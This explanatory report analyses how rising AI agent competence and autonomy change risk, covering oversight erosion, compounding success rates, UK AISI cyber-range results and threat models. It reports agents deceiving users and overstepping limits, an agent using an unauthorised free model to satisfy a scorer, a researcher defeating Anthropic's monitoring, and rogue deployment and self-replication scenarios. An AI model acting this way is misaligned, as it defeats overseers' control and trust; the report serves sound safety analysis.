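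Exposure seems to be growing quickly, though real figures are patchy. Anthropic later found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. If the number of runs grew in proportion, that doubling alone would cancel out a halving of misbehaviour per run, which is roughly the improvement Anthropic measured in deception between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

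At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete without human intervention doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose 62%, from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. Spending is a rough measure of use, since a long run costs more than a short one and prices change.

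### Why people check a good agent less

People may check a better agent less often, and for sound economic reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking a task costs $5 and catches 90% of errors, and that an error costs $1,000. If the agent gets 1% of tasks wrong, each check prevents an average loss of $9 and is worth making. If a better agent gets only 0.4% wrong, each check prevents an average loss of $3.60, which is less than the check costs, so it makes sense for the owner to stop checking.

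Since the change, uncaught errors have risen from one in 1,000 tasks to four in 1,000, while the owner's average cost per task, counting both checks and errors, has fallen from $6 to $4. But the agent's improvement has made anyone else whom the errors hurt four times as likely to suffer one. If better agents also work in ways that are harder to follow, as Anthropic says, each check costs more and owners will stop checking even sooner.

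Habit, like cost, weakens human review as agents become more competent. People tend to pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right, and so miss its rare errors. Psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms call this automation complacency. Reviewing an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks means approving hundreds of good results in a row, which is poor practice for spotting the bad one.

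Even people who review an agent's work may not judge it independently. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts made four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, selected at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

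The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited them to the AI.

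Analysts who followed the agent were not making a mistake, because both options were reasonable and the agent had been instructed to give way if the evidence went against it. The experiment therefore does not show that experts accept bad advice. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured a method that covered every farm, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme to all of them, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. The experiment suggests that a company shouldn't count a human reviewer as a fully separate safeguard if the reviewer has formed an opinion by talking to the agent.

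### What users of Claude Code do

The best evidence on how trust in agents grows comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

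Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

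Approval can also stop a harmful action before it happens, whereas an interruption works only if the user notices in time and has a way to stop the agent. Yue had only her phone with her and could not use it to stop her agent. Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible is reassuring, but that is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of almost a million.

People supervised agents less on more complex work. In agents built by other companies, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they didn't. Claude Code made up for a little of the difference by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as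 often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it is unknown whether it stopped at the right moments.

### Less freedom than the agent can handle

The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only one turn in 1,000 exceeded these lengths, and the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump when it released a new model. This suggests that capability alone doesn't determine how long people let an agent run. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably contributed.

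Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, agents could become more dangerous for a while without becoming more competent, as people gave them more autonomy. People would be trusting agents more, though earlier gains in competence would have made that trust possible.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The longest turns got shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling, and the newsletter Latent Space notes that they recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. That recovery looks more like an effect of capability than the earlier trend does. Anthropic also compares the longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours. The two are not directly comparable, as Anthropic warns, because an agent may do hours of human work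 in 42 minutes.

The model's horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate, so a user who wants dependable results also has good reason to limit its freedom. Whether users give an agent less freedom than it "can handle" depends on how much failure they will accept.

Results from Anthropic's own staff are more direct evidence of the overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

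Data from one company can't show how people treat other companies' agents. It also isn't clear that the same users became more trusting. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February used Claude Code about five times a day. People that enthusiastic may have been more trusting from the start. Some users may also have changed an approval setting they had always disliked. Most Claude Code sessions involve programming, where running the code quickly exposes many mistakes. Trust may grow more slowly in law or medicine, where checking is harder. Most importantly for the argument about danger, the study measures how much freedom people give agents, not how much harm resulted.

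### From reading to acting

Permissions also depend on which tools an agent has. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools for perception (such as searching a database), reasoning (such as using a calculator), and action (such as sending an email or editing a file).

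Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Total downloads rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. An agent with tools only for reading and reasoning can mislead its user, but it can't delete the user's files. Stein therefore separates an agent's tendency to misbehave, which depends on the underlying model, from its ability to cause harm when it does, which depends on its tools.

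Many of the popular new tools are general-purpose, letting an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and they are harder to restrict than specialised ones. A company that gives an agent a tool for transferring cryptocurrency knows what could go wrong. But an agent with a browser can download a file it needs or malware, and a simple list of permitted tools can't allow one and block the other.

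Most action tools support work of medium importance, such as administering computer systems. The main exception is finance, where the number of published tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, although private tools may do more.

The study is weaker evidence about actual use than its size suggests. A download shows only that somebody installed a package, perhaps just to try it, and Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages. The protocol dates from November 2024, so some of the shift towards action may have occurred because developers built the harder tools later. The data can't distinguish this from growing confidence in better models.

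Competence affects the supply of tools fairly directly, because agents now help to write them. The share of new packages with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Better coding agents make it easier to give every agent more tools.

### Permissions that outlast their reasons

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers by the security company Illumio, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier (Help Net Security, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026). Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has an interest in these findings because it sells security products,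 but the managers were admitting to their own failings.

Managers do not extend an agent's permissions every time its skill improves, and they can also reduce them. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. News of the break-in at Hugging Face, which came out between late July and the end of August, may have contributed to the drop, but so may a different mix of respondents.

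Changing a policy does not remove the access agents already have. Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and still had their login details and connections. Some of these may run only once a quarter, but 44% had not run in 180 days. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents, because the agents did not verify where a request came from. An intruder who did so would get the access the agent was given for a job it no longer does.

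### Weak systems in important positions

Forgotten agents are dangerous because of their access, even if they have little skill. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object more generally that the formula "more capable AI, greater danger" is too simple. They argue that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions, and that people can misuse a system to cause severe harm even if it has little autonomy.

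Wide deployment matters partly because it multiplies the number of runs and partly because it makes failures coincide. Stein notes that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model reaches every agent built on it. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year that an agent shuts down their ordering system. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies have one each year, on different days, and their competitors can fill the orders. If all the agents share a model and the only danger is a 1% chance a year of a faulty update, the average is still 100 failures a year. But a faulty update would shut down all 10,000 systems at once, even if the agents had no unusual skill, and there might be nobody left to fill the orders.

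The objection refutes the view that an incompetent system must be safe. It is weaker against the claim that today's agents would become more dangerous if they were more competent, since people often deploy a system widely because it is useful. But competence is only loosely connected to deployment, because a system only has to be good enough, or cheap enough, for its job. Jobs such as routing messages or approving routine orders require little skill, even when a great deal depends on them. A company can make a system in such a job less dangerous by limiting what it controls and trying updates on a few users first, without changing the system's competence.

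## Why competence can rise suddenly, and what a jump does to risk

People can widen an agent's access as its record improves only if its competence rises slowly enough to measure along the way. But on a long task, an agent's success rate can go from near zero to above 50% within one or two releases. This can happen even if the agent improves steadily at each step, because its chance of completing the whole task is the product of its chances of success at each step.

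### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each step right with probability *p*. It gets the first two right with probability *p* × *p*, the first three with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on:

Chance of finishing the task = *p*ⁿ

If *p* is the chance that the agent gets a single step right, its chance of finishing a 32-step task is 3% when *p* is 0.90, 19% at 0.95, 52% at 0.98 and 72% at 0.99. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore turns an agent that nearly always fails the task into one that usually finishes it, though in tests of single steps the change would look like a small improvement to an agent that already worked.

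The rise is easier to understand in terms of errors. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy per step cuts the error rate to a tenth. Halving the error rate has about the same effect as halving the length of the task, so the chance of finishing becomes roughly the square root of what it was. If that chance was small, its square root is much larger. The table shows what happens to tasks of three lengths as the error rate keeps halving.

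| Errors per step | 4 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 66% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 81% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 44% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 95% | 67% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 98% | 82% | 53% |

The agent improves by the same factor from each row to the next. Its gains on the four-step task soon shrink, while the 100-step task looks impossible for three rows and then becomes feasible.

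If an agent can try a task repeatedly, its chance of success starts to rise at a lower *p*. At *p* = 0.90, one try at the 32-step task succeeds 3% of the time, but ten independent tries give about a 30% chance of at least one success. Noticing mistakes helps even more. If the agent can spot each failed step and try it once more, its chance of success rises from 90% to 99% on each step and from 3% to 72% on the whole task, although its first attempts are no better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared failed runs by GPT-4 with those of a later model and found the later one markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

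The formula assumes that the steps are equally hard, that success at each step is independent of the others, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Real tasks often break all three assumptions. If an agent finds 31 steps easy but can't do the remaining one, its chance of finishing is zero until a new model can do that step, and then it jumps. Success at different steps can also be correlated. An agent that picks a good approach in half its runs (*p* = 0.99) and a bad one in the other half (*p* = 0.90) finishes 38% of the time, whereas an agent with the average *p* of 0.945 in every run would finish only 16%.

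*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for mathematical puzzles, but says that real reasoning is more structured than a chain that breaks at random. Many of the puzzles depend on one correct insight rather than a long, error-free derivation.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to METR's measurements. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaces steps with the time a task takes a skilled human:

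Chance of success = ½^(*t* ÷ *h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

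The model fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that an agent's 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% success on a task about four years after they reach 50%, or about two years after if horizons double every four months. Under the model, an attacker who needs only one success in ten tries can already use an agent on tasks more than three times as long as its 50% horizon.

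Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, *k*:

Chance of success = ½^((*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and the agents' *k* changed little as models improved. On a task four times as long as the agent's 50% horizon, a *k* of 0.6 gives a 20% success rate instead of the half-life model's 6%. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, it gives 84% instead of 93%.

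A lower *k* makes jumps in the success rate smaller. If an agent finishes a task 3% of the time and its horizon then doubles, its success rate rises to 17% under the half-life model, but only to 10% with a *k* of 0.6.

That comfort may be misplaced, because curves like METR's average over many tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose that each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is lower for some tasks than for others. Most successes on the longest tasks will then come from those with low failure rates, and the average success rate will fall slowly, as if an agent's risk of failure decreased the longer it worked.

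Running the same agent on the same task several times can help separate the two explanations. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found evidence against a falling or constant failure rate for five leading models, under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. On METR's revised set of tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. An alternative explanation is that human time is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty. The shape of the curve for a single dangerous task is therefore unknown, and the curve could be much steeper than the average one.

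### A simulated attack in 32 steps

One test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suits the formula unusually well. The test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a small corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's April results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten runs.

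AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished six of ten runs, as well as three of ten on a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. Under the formula, *p* only has to rise from about 0.963 to 0.984 for the agent to finish six runs instead of three. Calling this two-point gain small would be misleading, because it cuts the agent's error rate per step by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

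The rise on the 32-step test alone could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of their 20 runs between them, a gap of three or more would still occur about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on the second attack makes luck a less likely explanation.

The formula's predictions also don't fully match the results. With *p* at 0.963, Mythos Preview should have averaged 18 steps, but it averaged 22. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a *p* of about 0.953. It should then have finished about a fifth of its runs, but it finished none. Both agents got further on average than their completion rates would suggest, so the later steps were probably harder than the earlier ones.

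AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that when a model stalls, its record doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for one step or the ability to keep a long operation going. This makes progress difficult to forecast. Success may jump as soon as a new model can do the missing step, but it should rise more evenly if the problem was keeping the operation going.

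No model before Mythos Preview had finished the simulated attack, so counting finished attacks made Opus 4.6 look as harmless as a model from 2023. Counting steps gave a warning, because it showed that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway. By July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were coming close to completing the whole simulation.

### The test that was supposed to last

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed,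 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The fact that a task is a chain of small steps does not explain well why an agent would go from never finishing it to always finishing it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a different set of multi-step scenarios, where the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. If an agent made that gain on a single chain by making fewer errors per step, the same improvement would raise its success rate on a harder chain from 1% to only about 16%.

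A new kind of ability explains the jump better. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. If a test requires original research, a model that can't do research will fail every time, however careful it is.

Irregular's other results show how much the size of a jump depends on the test. On a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the highest level.

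The December result has limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. A configuration mistake also let the models start further inside it than AISI had intended. That may explain why the test was easier than planned, but GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage, so the mistake wouldn't explain why only the newer models solved the test.

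Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance could improve the result.

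### Jumps without a new model

In 2026, AISI found some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing in 2023, and most came with new generations of models. But the improved Mythos Preview was a later version of the same model, and agents can also become more capable without being retrained.

One way to raise an agent's competence suddenly is to spend more computation on each task. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The cap hardly mattered for older models, because they soon lost track of the task and extra tokens were wasted. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens.

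AISI caps its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so it can compare models over time, but allows up to 100 million on the 32-step test. A run at the higher limit cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. A developer that tests a model only with a small token budget may therefore learn less about its abilities than a customer who spends $85 on a run.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the token cap changes both agents' measured ability and how fast the best ones appear to improve. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so a larger budget widens the gap between generations. However, The Decoder notes that newer models scored worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of AISI's tasks.

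A better harness can have a similar effect. AISI runs its short hacking tasks with a simple harness and a low token cap, and acknowledges that both lead it to underestimate what models can do. Someone who gives the same model a better harness may therefore get a more capable agent than the one AISI measured, without retraining the model.

### Is progress smooth?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models and appeared, sometimes abruptly, in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model adds two numbers and its answer counts only if every digit is right. If it gets each of *n* digits right with probability *p*, its score follows *p*ⁿ, which stays low until *p* is high and then rises steeply. The same models improve smoothly when each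 correct digit earns partial credit.

Both descriptions can be true of the same model. Partial credit is better for predicting progress, but the all-or-nothing score that produces the leap is often the right one for judging harm that depends on an attack succeeding. An attack that fails at step 20 of 32 may do little damage.

The current dispute is about trends over time. METR first estimated that time horizons grow very regularly, doubling about every seven months, which multiplies them by about 3.3 each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised estimates of January 2026, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year. Its writer expects that pace to be temporary, because companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computation they devote to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and that share cannot keep growing at the same rate.

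AISI has repeatedly had to revise its estimate of how fast AI hacking ability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend too, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout the year and progress still exceeded them. A trend that looks smooth in hindsight is little help for planning ahead if each new model forces a revision.

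Measurement error makes the argument harder to settle. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but Lee thinks this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact because the margin of error was so wide. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If those people were too slow by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would be right. Progress would look faster than it was if they were especially slow on the longest tasks.

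Naam argues that work inside companies shows a much slower trend. He says the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could do at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted, and that the gap is widening.

METR's study of Anthropic, by contrast, estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026, including results for unreleased models. They measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

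METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It thinks the use of AI in research accounts for most of the change, perhaps 80%, though it is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reservations. The index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers must take much of the report on trust.

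The newsletter writer Zvi points out that someone who looks only at public releases could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. With unreleased internal models included, the data look like a continuing acceleration. This matters in practice because a company's staff can watch a new model improve for months, while customers and everyone else the model might affect get the whole improvement at once.

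A smooth rise in average performance can consist of many small jumps on individual tasks. Suppose that on a benchmark of 100 tasks, each month's model masters three that no earlier model could do at all. The average rises steadily by three points a month. But a company whose security depends on agents failing at one particular task loses that protection in a single month, and no one can tell from the average which month it will be.

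METR's data look somewhat like this. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that agents either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An overall success rate of 50% therefore mostly means that an agent can do half of the tasks, and less that it does each task half the time.

### Why a clean record expires

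A jump in competence makes experience with earlier models a weaker guide to the next one. Suppose agents have attempted a serious attack 100 times and failed every time. As with the blackmail test, 100 runs without a success are good evidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 3%. If the next model makes half as many errors per step, the *p*ⁿ formula turns a 3% chance of success into 17%, and if it makes a quarter as many, into 42%. The earlier failures therefore don't rule out success rates that high in the next model.

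Anthropic acknowledged that its experience with earlier models was a less reliable guide to Claude Mythos Preview, because the new model was so much more capable. After the December test, the NCSC went further and advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Some evidence of safety still holds after a jump in competence. A computer with no network connection keeps an agent off the internet however competent the agent is. A sandbox's clean record is weaker evidence, because perhaps no agent has yet been competent enough to find its flaws, as was true of OpenAI's package store at first.

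A jump can also do more harm than a gradual rise to the same level, because people need time to react. Suppose agents attempt one kind of attack 100 times a month, and organisations need two months after the first success to fix the weakness it exploits. If the success rate starts at 1% and doubles monthly, about three attacks will succeed before the fix. If it jumps straight to 50%, about 100 will. The early attacks in a gradual rise serve as a warning, provided that victims notice and report them.

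Preparing for a jump in competence already takes about as long as the next jump takes to arrive. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview first finished the 32-step test, and AISI needed five months to build the test that GPT-6 Astra then solved. A company that reviews its security once a year could go through two changes of this size between reviews. Staff habits also lag, because people who learned to supervise an agent by watching its predecessor fail will look for the predecessor's mistakes.

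Defenders can use better models too, and AISI reports that they have used recent ones to make significant advances in finding flaws. How much this helps depends on how long they have before attackers get something similar. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the more recent jumps.

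A few months is enough to repair a flaw in a system that somebody maintains. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old systems that nobody can update or monitor. He admits that only the urgency of this advice is new.

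## Threat models that depend on what agents cannot yet do

A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular harm could happen and what could prevent it. Several of the most serious threat models for AI agents include at least one step that agents still do badly or have never shown they can do. The table lists four in which no human intends the harm.

| Threat | What agents would have to do | Ability still missing or unproven | What would change if they gained it |
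|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment in an AI company | Get computing power, run unnoticed and survive an investigation | Staying hidden from people who are looking | The company could no longer count on stopping the agents within days |
| Self-replication | Get money, computers and a copy of the model, then keep the copy running | Setting up copies and keeping them running | Shutting down the original would not end the problem |
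| Sabotage of AI research | Spoil research or safety tests, or shape the next model | Shaping the next model towards a chosen goal | A fault could outlast the model that introduced it |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Find flaws, combine them and keep going while people fight back | Beating an alert security team | The number of serious attacks would no longer depend on the number of skilled attackers |

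### Rogue deployment inside an AI company

A rogue deployment could start most easily inside an AI company, where agents work close to large amounts of computing power and often have the same access as the employees they work for. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026. The companies let METR read the models' raw chains of thought and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

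The agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one test, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR found them much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

In *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin links this pattern to feedback. An agent can try a hundred ways to speed up a program and keep the fastest, but it can't use the same trial and error to hide from an investigator, because the first failure may give it away.

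Agents showed poor judgement in METR's tests. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Agents that attempted sabotage gave incoherent justifications or checked their own sabotage in ways that attracted attention. Agents also did poorly at open-ended work with no hostile purpose. Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

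According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Most of METR's evidence suggests a narrow motive, since agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

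An agent might still start a rogue deployment just to get extra computing power to finish its work. Wiblin describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the output, then found and used a different model that someone was offering free online.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed too. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's with modest effort. He had one advantage over a real model because nobody monitored his notes. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his planning, and the most advanced models still had to reason in words to solve hard problems. Rein estimated that a rogue agent at Anthropic would get caught within days, or weeks at most, and that staff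 could then undo most of what it had done.

METR therefore concluded that agents at all four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

A hypothetical example shows how much the danger depends on whether agents can avoid revealing mistakes. Suppose the agents in a rogue deployment have a 50% chance of exposing it by mistake in any five-day period. Its chance of lasting 30 days is then about 1.6% (½⁶). If the agents made such mistakes a sixth as often, the chance would be 50%. The company would then often have to trace a month of hidden changes instead of a few days' worth, and some of those changes might have weakened its monitoring.

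A new model can bring such a change without any company intending it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole run before restoring limited access.

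### How far to trust METR's assessment

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave the exercise silently before approving its information for publication. Readers therefore can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. If one did, the four that remained might look better than the industry as a whole.

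METR also admits that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it could not solidly defend the claim and the claim was not important to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its findings.

The more serious limit is the assessment's age. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In October it published a narrower study of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. In November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the spring findings to describe what agents could do "already today". By then the assessment was eight months old, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown in July how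 long a large group of agents could work before anybody stopped them.

That episode is only partial evidence that agents have learned to hide. The agents left extensive records, and METR's conclusion is about a company that is actively looking for a rogue deployment, while OpenAI was not actively looking for one.

### Self-replication

If a model could copy itself onto computers outside the company, it might survive a shutdown. AISI divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting a copy on other computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. Its benchmark, RepliBench, tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 groups. When AISI first published the benchmark, the five leading models it had tested posed no credible threat of self-replication,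 though they succeeded at many of the components.

Progress since 2023 has been fast. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

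A model's 60% score on separate components can overstate its chance of copying itself. If the four abilities were independent and a model had a 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The real chance could be much lower, because the models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies and keep them running. AISI also used simplified tasks in isolated environments, where a model didn't have to stay undetected.

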